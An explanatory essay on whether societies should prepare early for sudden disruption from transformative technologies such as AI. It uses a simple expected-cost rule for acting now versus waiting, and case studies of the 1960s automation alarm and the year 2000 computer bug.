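# Preparing Early for Sudden Instability from Transformative Technologies

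## What preparing for sudden instability means, and when it pays

A transformative technology is one that can change the economy or society as deeply as industrialisation did. Changes on that scale have mostly taken decades, which gave people time to retrain, move house and write new laws. Sudden destabilisation happens when disruption spreads across many sectors too fast for people and institutions to adapt in this way. People have long disagreed about whether a society should spend money and effort preparing for such disruption before any harm is visible. Americans debated this over automation in the 1960s, as did the owners of computer systems over the year 2000 bug in the 1990s, and economists are now debating it over artificial intelligence (AI).

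Preparing for a shock that never comes wastes money and may frighten people needlessly, but a government that waits may not have time to build the measures it needs before a shock arrives.

### What makes a disruption sudden

Speed matters here only relative to how fast institutions can deal with the consequences. In an invented example, 2 million people in a country will lose their jobs to a new technology, and the employment service can place at most 150,000 people a year in new work. If the losses are spread evenly over twenty years, 100,000 people a year need help, which is within the service's capacity. If each of them spends a year on benefits of 20,000, the bill is 2 billion a year. If the same losses come over two years, a million people a year need help, and 1.7 million are still waiting at the end of the second year. Benefits then cost 34 billion a year, far more than a fund built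 for 2 billion, or even 4 billion, could pay, and the service needs more than eleven further years to clear the queue.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, modelled such a queue for AI. He fixed the share of labour tasks that AI eventually takes over at 35% and varied only how quickly firms adopt it. Adoption climbs from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast one. Displaced workers enter a retraining system that can finish only so many people a year. While the queue is short, a worker gets through in about nine and a half months on average. By his formula, a queue twice the size of the system's yearly capacity stretches that to more than two years, and some of those waiting give up and take a disability pension or early retirement. Retrained workers also arrive in their new jobs at around the same time, which pushes down wages there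 and makes staying in the queue even less attractive. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% in the slow case to 26% in the fast one.

These percentages deserve some caution. The 8% is an input that Levy Yeyati took from a US survey of displaced workers. He also assumed a retraining capacity equal to the peak yearly flow of job losses in the slow case. With half that capacity, the two shares become 24% and 45%. The general result is more reliable than the exact numbers, because faster adoption raised the cost of workers dropping out at every capacity he tried.

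The number of sectors a technology affects matters because people who lose work in one sector usually look for it in another. A laid-off weaver can look for work in a shop or a hospital as long as shops and hospitals are hiring. A technology that affects all of them in the same few years removes those options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly says that the size of AI's effect on work depends on how broadly capable the systems become, as well as on how fast they improve and how fast firms adopt them.

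AI can improve across many tasks without improving suddenly, however. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on realistic job tasks, reports broad improvement and projects that it will unfold over several years. This evidence suggests that AI is unlikely to overtake people across large groups of tasks from one year to the next, and that governments still have time to build institutions. It also suggests that few kinds of text-based work are fully sheltered from AI. But the evidence concerns what AI can do, and the effects on work also depend on employers' decisions.

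Those decisions can reinforce one another. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) start from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that replacing a worker saves a firm 30 but removes 50 of spending from its market. A single firm that owned the whole market would keep the worker. With ten equal firms, each bears only 5 of the 50 lost when it replaces a worker, so they all replace workers and together lose more than they save. In the model, this happens even when every firm foresees the outcome exactly. Because the firms choose only once, the model shows that layoffs go too far, but not whether they accelerate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also grant that displacement has largely corrected itself in the past, as new tasks and occupations appeared.

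The same loss of spending can spread between sectors. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) simulates a jump in AI adoption in a developing economy where many people work informally, outside registered firms. In the simulation, formal employers hire less, wage income falls, and demand for informal goods drops too, so the informal sector shrinks just when people might turn to it for work. The damage is much smaller if AI mostly complements workers. Finance is another possible channel. University of Chicago economist Rajan (2026) asks whether a financial crisis would follow if AI companies could not service their growing debts.

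None of this makes a sudden shock likely. In a February 2026 speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr treated it as one of several possibilities. In his gradual scenario, the economy avoids widespread joblessness (Axios, *Fed governor Barr*, 2026). In a rapid one, a "jobless boom" leaves many people "essentially unemployable" (Lichtenberg, *Fortune*, 2026). The data at the time pointed to gradual adoption.

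### Preparation, prevention and restriction

Preparation means building the capacity to absorb or respond to a shock. The term comes from disaster planning. *Preparedness* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists contingency plans, stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and training exercises as examples. For a wave of job losses, the equivalents would be spare places in retraining programs, or a benefit system whose staff and software can handle ten times the usual claims.

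Prevention aims to stop harm from arising. UNDRR's *Prevention* (2017) gives the examples of dams that eliminate flood risk and buildings designed to survive any likely earthquake. Replacing a faulty component in a computer system before it fails is also prevention.

Restriction limits the technology that may cause the shock, for example by capping its use or requiring a licence. It can prevent harm, but it also holds back the technology's benefits, which preparation need not do. In Levy Yeyati's model, at the reference level of retraining capacity, the benefits of faster AI adoption outweigh the harm to workers only if AI raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. Doubling that capacity lowers the threshold to 3.4%. A country that prepares can therefore accept faster adoption, so a person can consistently support more retraining places and oppose a licence requirement.

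Precaution means acting against a possible harm before anyone has established how likely or how large it is, and it can take any of these forms. Lawyers and philosophers dispute how strict a general principle of precaution should be. But for a single measure with a price, simple arithmetic helps a lot in deciding whether it is worth taking.

### A rule for choosing between acting now and waiting

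Suppose that preparing now costs C. The alternative is to wait. With probability p the shock comes, and then everything turns on the warning. If it comes in time, the society prepares late, at a cost K that is usually higher than C because the work is hurried. If it comes too late, the society suffers the full loss L. Let q be the chance, given a shock, that the warning comes too late. The expected cost of waiting is then

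p × [(1 − q) × K + q × L]

and preparing now pays when C is smaller than this amount.

Suppose C = 10, p = 5%, K = 15 and L = 400, in any unit of money. If warning always comes in time (q = 0), the expected cost of waiting is 5% of 15, or 0.75. Paying 10 to avoid that would be foolish, even though the possible loss is forty times the cost of preparing. If warning comes too late half the time, the expected cost of waiting rises to 5% of 207.5, or about 10.4, so preparing now is slightly cheaper. The two options cost the same when q is about 48%. The table shows the expected cost of waiting at other probabilities of a shock, for comparison with the 10 that preparing costs.

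| Chance that warning comes too late (q) | Shock 1% likely | Shock 5% likely | Shock 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 25% | 1.1 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 10.4 | 42 |
| 100% | 4 | 20 | 80 |

In the bottom row, the formula reduces to a rule that weather forecasters have long used. According to *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), someone who can avoid a loss L by paying C should pay when the probability of the event exceeds C/L. With the figures above, that threshold is 2.5%. Their rule has no K because a governor who has not evacuated the city before the hurricane arrives cannot do so afterwards. Stephenson's 2025 paper on warnings of extreme hazards includes the hit rate, the share of events that forecasters predict, which plays much the same role as 1 − q here.

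In the example, q matters at least as much as p, the probability that the shock will come, although arguments about early preparation tend to focus on p. The value of q depends partly on a measure's lead time, which is how long it takes to prepare before it works. A payment that a ministry can start within a month needs a month's warning, while a new training system may need five years' warning. For the same shock, q may therefore be close to zero for the payment and close to one for the training system, so a government can sensibly start on the training system and hold the payment in reserve. Where lead times are short and late repairs cost little more than early ones, the best policy may be fix on failure, which means repairing faults when they appear.

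A shock from AI would give considerable warning if job losses follow the steady improvement described in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that they will. While firms mix people and machines, better AI displaces people gradually within each firm. But an industry may split into firms staffed only by people and firms run only by machines, and then a small further improvement in AI can drive all the human firms out of the market at once. Unemployment in such an economy might rise slowly for a while and then spike, so the slow rise would be a poor guide to what follows. Nobody has observed this, and whether it happens depends on how the value of combining people and machines changes as AI systems get better at coordinating. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also warn that AI moves supply and demand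 at the same time, which blurs the signals central banks use to judge the state of the economy.

The rule assumes that early preparation works fully, which may not be true in a real case. If preparation, early or late, averts only four fifths of the loss, the threshold at which acting now beats waiting rises from q = 48% to about 61%. If it averts only half, acting now never beats waiting in this example. The rule is also based only on average costs. A society that could not survive the loss would have reason to spend more on preparation than the rule justifies, just as people pay more for house insurance than they expect to lose on average.

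A more serious difficulty is estimating p, q and L. Weather forecasters run their models many times and count how often a storm appears, and they can check their record after a season. There is no such record for a one-off technological shock. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive have moved earlier and closer together, but that reasonable experts still disagree on substantive grounds and may continue to disagree until the outcome is known.

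Critics of early action can object that if nobody knows L, an advocate can always assume a larger one. Raising the loss in the example from 400 to 4,000 makes preparing worthwhile once q exceeds 5%. Critics can argue that a rule anyone can satisfy by imagining a worse disaster doesn't prevent bad spending, especially when there are so many disasters to imagine. The arithmetic partly answers this objection by showing which estimate a proposal depends on.

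With a 5% chance of a shock, preparing can be worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 200. People, including skeptics, can argue about whether it does without knowing the exact loss.

### What waiting can buy

Waiting has a value of its own when it brings information. Economists call this quasi-option value. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, and nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. If the owner waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it then yields 140. If it proves ordinary, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. Waiting lets the owner choose the better result in either case, which committing today does not.

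The same reasoning applies to the choice above. Committing to prepare costs 10, and committing never to prepare costs 20 on average. Waiting costs 0.75 if warning is reliable, so the chance to learn before deciding is worth 9.25. That value falls as q rises and reaches zero when q is 48%. The OECD chapter adds that delay has no benefit if the ignorance cannot be resolved, and that the damage from a problem such as global warming may grow while governments wait. It may be impossible to recover money spent on needless preparation or to undo the harm from preparing too late.

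*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, compares full deployment with waiting and with a small trial. A firm that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about its own operations, while a trial builds some capability and leaves the larger decision open. This suggests that governments could take a middle course and spend on lowering q, the chance of a late warning. Suppose that spending 2 on better employment data and a tested plan cuts q from 50% to 20%. The expected cost of waiting falls to 4.6, and the total of 6.6 is less than the expected cost of either preparing in full or simply waiting. The plan needs a trigger, which is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, for switching a policy on or off. Without one, officials may have the data in time and still spend the warning period arguing over how to interpret it.

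A no-regret measure is worth taking even if the feared shock never comes. For example, a faster benefit system also helps people in ordinary recessions. Other measures are useful only if the shock comes, but little is lost if it doesn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this as one reason to prepare society for the very rapid technological progress that could follow once AI does most AI research.

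### False alarms, alarmism and the preparedness paradox

A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have come even if no one had responded. Good decisions produce many of them. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assign dollar values to Aesop's fable. Responding to a shout costs six villagers an hour's work each at $10, or $60 in total, while a wolf would cost them three sheep at $200 each, or $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, and up to 90% of his shouts may be false alarms. Similarly, a society that prepares for twenty unrelated shocks, each 5% likely, should expect nineteen of them not to happen.

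Alarmism, by contrast, means warning with more confidence, scale or urgency than the evidence supports. Whether a warning is alarmist depends on its wording and the evidence available at the time. If the evidence supports a 5% chance of a shock, a forecaster who calls the shock certain is alarmist even if it comes, while one who says 5% is not alarmist even if nothing happens. Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, examined the wording used in the dispute over climate change, reviewing the evidence for terms such as "catastrophic", "rapid" and "irreversible".

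Judging a preparation afterwards is harder. Suppose the society in the example spends its 10, the shock comes, and the preparation works. The accounts show 10 spent and no disaster, just as they would if the shock had never come. Successful preparation removes the visible harm that would have shown it was needed, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to look beyond the people who prepared, for instance at others who faced the same hazard and did nothing.

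*Correction to the last paragraph before "What waiting can buy": the sentence beginning "I think is not the voice" is a drafting error and should read "The arithmetic supplies a partial answer, because it shows which estimate a proposal hangs on."*

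## The automation alarm of the 1960s

In March 1964 a group of American writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They warned that computers and automatic machinery were breaking the link between jobs and income, and that the country would soon need another way to support its people. A government commission then studied the question and disagreed, while unemployment fell. It still recommended an income floor, public jobs and more free education.

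### What the memorandum claimed

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) saw revolutions under way in weapons, human rights and production, and wrote mostly about production. It called the combination of computers and self-regulating machines "cybernation". The 26 people who signed the letter to Johnson included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the publisher of *Scientific American*, the president of the packinghouse workers' union, a car worker and two student activists.

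Most people can buy things only because they have a job, and the committee argued that cybernated industry could produce almost without limit while employing fewer and fewer people. Those who lost their jobs would live on small benefits and buy little, so firms would sell less and lay off more workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a similar loss of spending in their model of AI layoffs. The committee also thought that military and space spending, about a tenth of national output, was hiding much of the existing unemployment.

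As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour worked had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the historical average. Unemployment had been at least 5.5% since the decade began, and was about 30% among Black teenagers. The committee estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out the many who had given up looking. It thought most of those who had given up would never return to the labor force.

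"The Triple Revolution" mainly proposed an adequate income for every individual and family as a matter of right. For the transition, it called for 100,000 additional teachers a year, at least $2 billion a year for public works and up to a million low-cost homes a year. It rejected calls to slow technology down so that industry could adapt, but it also called for the government to use its licensing power to regulate the "speed and direction of cybernation". Its program therefore combined preparation with some restriction. It warned that without such policies the nation would fall into "unprecedented economic and social disorder".

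Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected to the transition program in a footnote. They expected machines to fill the new jobs too, which would make job creation pointless.

### How the commission tested the claim

A White House aide replied that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM. They published their report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

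If machines were replacing workers at a revolutionary rate, output per hour should have jumped. The commission found that it had grown by 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Much of that increase came from farming. Outside agriculture, growth had risen only from 2% to 2.5%. The commission concluded that technical progress had sped up without a sharp break, and that a break was unlikely in the next ten years.

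That forecast was based partly on extending a trend and partly on how long new technologies take to reach the market and spread. In a study of 20 major innovations for the commission, Frank Lynn found that the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. New technologies then took several more years to spread. The commission inferred that almost anything able to transform the economy by 1975 must already be visible in commercial development.

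The commission reasoned that to keep unemployment from rising, output had to grow by roughly the sum of the growth in productivity and in the labour force, less any fall in working hours. It expected productivity to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, with hours falling by perhaps 0.3% or 0.4%, so output would have to grow by about 4.3% a year. Output had grown by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, when unemployment rose, and by slightly more than 4.5% a year after that, when unemployment fell.

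This arithmetic alone cannot identify the cause, since the same gap can be described as productivity growing too fast or spending growing too slowly. The memorandum's answer was that raising demand fast enough had proved impossible. But Congress cut taxes in early 1964, demand grew, and unemployment dropped from 5.4% to about 4% by the time the commission reported.

Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the memorandum, made a better argument in Commentary's *Automation and the State*. He wrote that the economy had recently grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the displaced, young and unskilled workers who most needed them. If he was right, more spending would help only people whose skills were already in demand. The commission's figures for 1965 are evidence against this. Unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or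 less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among high school graduates, and only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front and reach the less educated workers at the back when they need enough people.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date* gives annual employment data from before, during and after the alarm.

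| Year | Unemployment rate | People in work (millions) | Share of people aged 16 and over in work or looking for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 4.3% | 64.1 | 59.6% |
| 1961 | 6.7% | 65.7 | 59.3% |
| 1963 | 5.7% | 67.8 | 58.7% |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 69.3 | 58.7% |
| 1966 | 3.8% | 72.9 | 59.2% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 77.9 | 60.1% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 85.8 | 61.2% |

The committee was right that people had been leaving the labour force, as the last column shows for the years up to 1963, but wrong to expect the trend to continue. By 1969 the share had passed its 1957 level, and 10 million more people had jobs than in 1963.

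Military spending during the Vietnam War helped to bring unemployment down in the later 1960s, which makes it harder to say whether peacetime policy would have been enough. The war doesn't help the memorandum's claim about technology, though. A defender could say that it hid the damage, as the committee had said of earlier military budgets, but if machines had made millions of workers useless to employers, extra spending of any kind would not have got them hired. Bell added, replying to critics in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, that West Germany, France, Japan and several other countries had enjoyed full employment for ten years without a war.

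### Herbert Simon's criticism

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, shared the committee's high expectations of computers. Bell reported that Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon argued from comparative advantage, the principle that people move to the work in which machines outdo them by the smallest margin. If computers do arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but take dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, employers will want fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand employees.

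The book also contains a result about wages, which Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) recovered. According to this result, new technology cannot lower the wages of all workers, and it should raise the average wage if capital, such as machinery, becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods. Some workers could still suffer large losses while the average rises.

In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, Simon pointed out that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of technological change at nearly its 1966 pace. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs. He also thought that the alarm did harm, because it used up "worrying capacity" that people needed for real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

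### What failed

The committee said that the growing ability of machines was the underlying cause of unemployment in the early 1960s. The recovery showed within two years that this was mostly wrong, so it is too generous to call the committee right but early.

The forecast for the "very near future" also failed. To the extent that the committee meant a more distant future, the 1960s could not test its forecast, but the following decades did not bear it out either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 55.7% of people aged 16 and over had jobs in 1964 and 59.7% did in 2016, so a government that had planned for the end of work would have waited more than fifty years without seeing it.

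The harm was real in some industries and places. The number of farm owners and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. The commission described Appalachia, a coal region, as evidence of the country's failure to cope. It also found that nonwhite workers were about twice as likely as white workers to be unemployed. The committee mistakenly took what had happened in particular industries and places as a sign of what was about to happen everywhere.

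The prediction that machines would make most workers unnecessary was a false alarm, not a case of the preparedness paradox, in which the response to a warning prevents the disaster. The tax cut came before the memorandum, and Congress never created a right to an income. The committee had told Johnson that his War on Poverty seemed bound to fall short. Unemployment might well have stayed high without the tax cut, but the cause would have been an ordinary shortage of demand.

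The commission's optimism was also partly misplaced. Its employment projections for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment, on the grounds that neither the public nor its officials would allow another period of slow growth. Unemployment that year was 8.5%.

### Which proposals were worth having anyway

The commission wrote that its interest in income support came from "economic progress, not fear of technological change". Its recommendations can therefore help separate measures that were worth taking whether or not the alarm was right from those that made sense only if it was.

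The commission's strongest case was for education. It recommended two years of free public education after high school and retraining throughout life. It cited studies that found that education earned returns comparable to those of other investments, and that a federal retraining program covered its cost through economic gains alone.

Better unemployment insurance would also have been useful whatever happened with automation. American benefits replaced about 35% of former earnings on average, against more than half in most of the European countries the commission compared. The commission recommended higher benefits, paid for longer, and a national computer system to match workers with vacancies. Both would have been heavily used during the high unemployment of 1975.

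The case for public jobs depended more on circumstances. The commission proposed an initial $2 billion for 500,000 jobs, or $4,000 each, in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. Because managers would need time to organise the work, it wanted a permanent program that could expand or shrink with local unemployment. That is sensible, but the program's value depends on officials actually shrinking it when unemployment is low. At 3.5% unemployment, a large program risks competing with other employers for workers.

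Income support is the clearest example of how much depends on design. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which pays money to households whose income falls below a set level. The versions under discussion would have cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. There were good reasons to consider one even without a wave of automation. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received public assistance, and those who did usually lost a dollar of it for every dollar they earned. A negative income tax could let them keep part of their earnings.

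The committee's unconditional income was riskier. The committee justified it by predicting that work would disappear, but Bell made a strong reply in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He argued that the country could not meet its needs in health, education and housing without full employment. If the government had set benefits on the assumption that millions of people were no longer needed, it might have drawn them out of work just as employers were about to hire 10 million more. Licensing the pace of automation would have been even harder to defend, because it would have held back productivity to prevent a job shortage that had another cause.

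### How much one false alarm proves

By 1966, economists were already pointing out that earlier warnings about automation had been wrong. In *Automation*, Brozen (1966) recalled that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted in 1949 "a decade or more of ruin and despair" from mass unemployment. Brozen remarked that the ruin had been postponed by at least 17 years, and that people were still predicting it for the near future. His point counts against the forecasters as well as the forecast. If they predict mass unemployment whatever the machines can do, we can't learn anything about the machines from their predictions.

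A longer record of harmless waves of technology should reassure people more. Suppose a person gives even odds to two views. The first is that economies always find new work for displaced people. The second is that each wave of technology has a 20% chance of causing lasting mass unemployment. The chance that the next wave causes lasting mass unemployment is then 10%. One harmless wave lowers it to about 9%, and five lower it to about 5%. A single false alarm is therefore much weaker evidence than a long series of them. Even after five harmless waves, the remaining risk may be worth preparing for if the potential loss is large enough.

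This calculation assumes that each new technology will affect employment much as earlier ones did. The economist Wassily Leontief challenged that assumption when he reviewed the commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He imagined a national commission on the employment of horses, meeting in 1907. The number of horses in the United States had been rising for as long as records existed, and their rations had improved while their hours fell. The horse commission would have projected that these trends would continue. Horse numbers peaked at about 20 million around 1910, and then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them, slowly at first and then very fast. Meanwhile, farm output per horse soared, which looked like progress by the usual measure. Leontief returned to that problem in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), noting that calls completed per telephone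 operator are highest when only one operator remains.

Leontief's fable counters Simon's appeal to the past fifty years, because a good record with older machines does not show that a different kind of machine is safe. It also exposes a gap in the argument from comparative advantage, since horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some tasks but were still not worth their feed. The comparison is weaker as a forecast, because people can learn new occupations, own shares in the machines and vote for a different distribution of income. Leontief himself said that no society would allow people to be displaced as horses were. The fable also does not show that the commission was wrong about the ten years it considered, since it had looked at technologies then in development as well as past trends.

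A new warning therefore needs evidence about the new technology. The footnote by Theobald and Boggs suggests checking whether machines can also take the jobs that displaced workers would move to, since only then are those workers in the position of the horses. The computers of the 1960s could not take those jobs. In the same essay of August 1965, Bell cited a Labor Department study of 36 large industries, which found no likelihood of computerisation within ten years in 16 of them and only office uses in another six. AI may differ, since *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* presents evidence that it is improving across most text-based work at once.

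## The year 2000 computer bug

The year 2000 bug, or Y2K, was a fault in computer programs that stored the year as two digits. In 2000, these programs would read the year as "00" and could treat it as 1900. Unlike the automation alarm of the 1960s, the Y2K warning concerned a known fault with a fixed date, and governments and companies acted on it. Americans alone spent about $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, even in countries that had done much less, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or mostly wasted money.

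### How the fault worked

Programmers adopted two-digit years in the 1950s and 1960s, when computer memory was expensive and 2000 seemed far away. In *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a report for the US Department of Commerce, Brown and Campbell (1999) explained that the practice continued after memory became cheaper because programmers usually built new software by modifying old software. As a result, very few systems in the late 1990s were free of code or records from the 1970s and 1980s.

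The fault mattered wherever a program subtracted one year from another. To find the age of someone born in 1935, a pension program would compute 99 − 35 = 64 in 1999 and 00 − 35 = −35 a year later. It might then stop, reject the record or pay the wrong amount. Programs that handled future dates could fail before 2000, for example when a shop's terminal treated a card with the expiry date "00" as long expired.

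Embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, were a separate worry. Some pumps, traffic lights and train controls measured elapsed time by subtracting one clock reading from another. A chip running at midnight might calculate that time had gone backwards, while an identical chip switched on the next morning would work normally. Nobody knew how many machines contained such chips.

Faulty programs that were each only a nuisance might together have caused a disaster in two ways. Systems depend on each other, so a failure at a credit-checking company could block sales in shops whose own computers worked. Unrelated faults might also appear in the same few days and overwhelm the programmers who could fix them, much as sudden job losses can overwhelm a retraining system. Brown and Campbell thought a cascade unlikely in the United States, because competing networks and means of payment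 could stand in for each other. Others were more worried, including the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni (1998). In *Year 2000 Recession?*, he advised readers to "prepare for the worst" and forecast a worldwide recession, mainly because he expected disruption to oil supplies.

### Repair and its price

The most thorough repair was to store years as four digits. Where that was impractical, programmers used a method called windowing. In an example from The Conversation, a program treats 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s, which works until 2051. Some organisations set their clocks back, which kept machines running but left the fault in place. Owners often replaced equipment that had a faulty chip.

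Fixing the bug required extensive testing as well as changes to the code. The railway company Union Pacific had 7,000 programs, totalling 12 million lines of code, and expected to need 200,000 hours to convert them. Brown and Campbell reported that testing could take up to half the total cost, because repairs can introduce new faults. Some experts found that 5 to 10% of software was still defective after repair and extensive checks.

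In the terms used earlier, repair was prevention, and contingency planning was preparation for the failures that repair might miss. Companies stockpiled supplies, worked out how to run equipment by hand and kept technicians on call over the New Year holiday. The US government opened a coordination centre with about 175 to 200 staff, and its emergency management agency put about 800 employees on duty.

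The $100 billion is the Commerce Department's estimate for the years 1995 to 2001, or about $365 for each US resident. It is rough because companies often could not separate Y2K work from ordinary maintenance. Brown and Campbell were confident only that the total was at least $50 billion and probably no more than $150 billion. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion of the estimated $100 billion. The research firm International Data Corporation made a slightly higher estimate in October 1999 and broke it down by year, with projections for 2000 and 2001.

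| Year | US spending on Y2K ($ billion) | Share of the total spent by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.6 | 4% |
| 1996 | 15.5 | 18% |
| 1997 | 27.3 | 42% |
| 1998 | 31.9 | 70% |
| 1999 | 28.9 | 95% |
| 2000 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 2001 | 0.6 | 100% |

Estimates of worldwide spending are even less reliable. The highest commonly cited figure, $500 billion, came from a Newsweek journalist, while International Data Corporation estimated $320 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, put private spending at $200 billion.

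Commerce Secretary William Daley said in November 1999, before anyone could check, that doing nothing would have cost far more, according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999).

### The Senate committee's defence

The US Senate set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem in April 1998. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee concluded that the effort had been justified and the spending necessary. It based this judgment on what its members knew in 1998 and early 1999, when testimony and research had convinced them that the threat was real and that inaction was too dangerous. This is the right standard because policymakers can use only the evidence available when they decide.

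The committee had expected the United States to do well. The main federal agencies, for example, had increased the share of their critical systems that were ready from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The committee was more surprised by how well less prepared countries had done, and it suggested four reasons:

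- Outsiders knew little about how far other countries had automated services such as electricity and telephones, or how well they had prepared.
- Late starters got a lot done in the last two months of 1999, using lessons from the countries ahead of them or simply setting their clocks back.
- Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed the host countries to prepare.
- Countries that had left it too late for repairs relied on contingency plans, and manual operation and extra staff let them deal with problems quickly.

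The committee also reported that the expected failure rate for embedded chips fell sharply. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but testing in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the expected rate to 0.001%. For plants with 10,000 chips each, the forecast dropped from 200–300 failures per plant to one failure for every ten plants. This helps explain why so little went wrong, but it weakens the case for the spending, because part of the fear came from an estimate that was at least 2,000 times too high. The International Y2K Cooperation Center added that when chips in power and telephone equipment did "fail", they often produced incorrect management information without interrupting service.

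Hundreds of small failures did occur. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. The Senate committee warned that the full number would probably never be known, because organisations had no reason to publicise faults they had fixed. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many incidents in some of those countries.

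### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger before the date change. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) argued that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired faults as they appeared, an approach known as "fix on failure", except in a few critical systems.

Some of his reasons held regardless of how the date change turned out. All software has faults, and organisations have long known how to work around them. Simple programs must have got dates wrong in every leap year since the 1960s, yet nobody had reported serious trouble. A machine whose embedded chip needed the correct date would stop working whenever someone changed its battery, so engineers had probably built few important machines that way.

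Quiggin also compared places that had prepared to different degrees. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. That November, a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Eastern Europe did almost nothing, and some Western governments planned to evacuate diplomatic staff. Many of the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States were unprepared. None of these places or groups suffered serious disruption.

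Quiggin's last argument was based on the timing of failures. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% would occur during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later in 2000, which implied about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Nobody had reported a critical system failing in 1999, so he reasoned that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if repairs stopped. He considered the evidence sufficient early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year.

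### How much the quiet of 1999 proved

Seeing no failures puts a limit on how common they are, but it does not show that they are impossible. If critical failures happen independently and three are expected in a year, there is still a 5% chance of seeing none. A whole year without one therefore rules out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only an expected number above three. With Gartner's proportions, that limit allows for five or six critical failures in 2000. The limit was looser in mid-1999 because at most half of that year's failures were due by then, so even 14 critical failures could still have been on the way. That risk was easier to tolerate in systems that sold bus tickets than in systems that ran a power grid.

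The failures of 1999 were also a poor sample of those to come. According to Brown and Campbell, early errors tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can often do without for a while. Equipment that would fail only if running at midnight on 31 December could give no warning. Many organisations had already repaired their most important systems, so serious failures were rare partly because of the spending that Quiggin was criticising. He could fairly reply that some poorly prepared organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble.

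Some Y2K failures occurred before 2000. In a survey of large American companies by the consultancy Cap Gemini, 75% had already had a Y2K failure by late summer 1999, up from 55% the previous December, according to ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999). Financial errors or losses were the most common kind, at 92%. Only 2% reported business disruptions, according to ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999). In one case, described in Computerworld's *Y2K glitches rise*, the retailer Sears could not schedule orders with one manufacturer for a few days.

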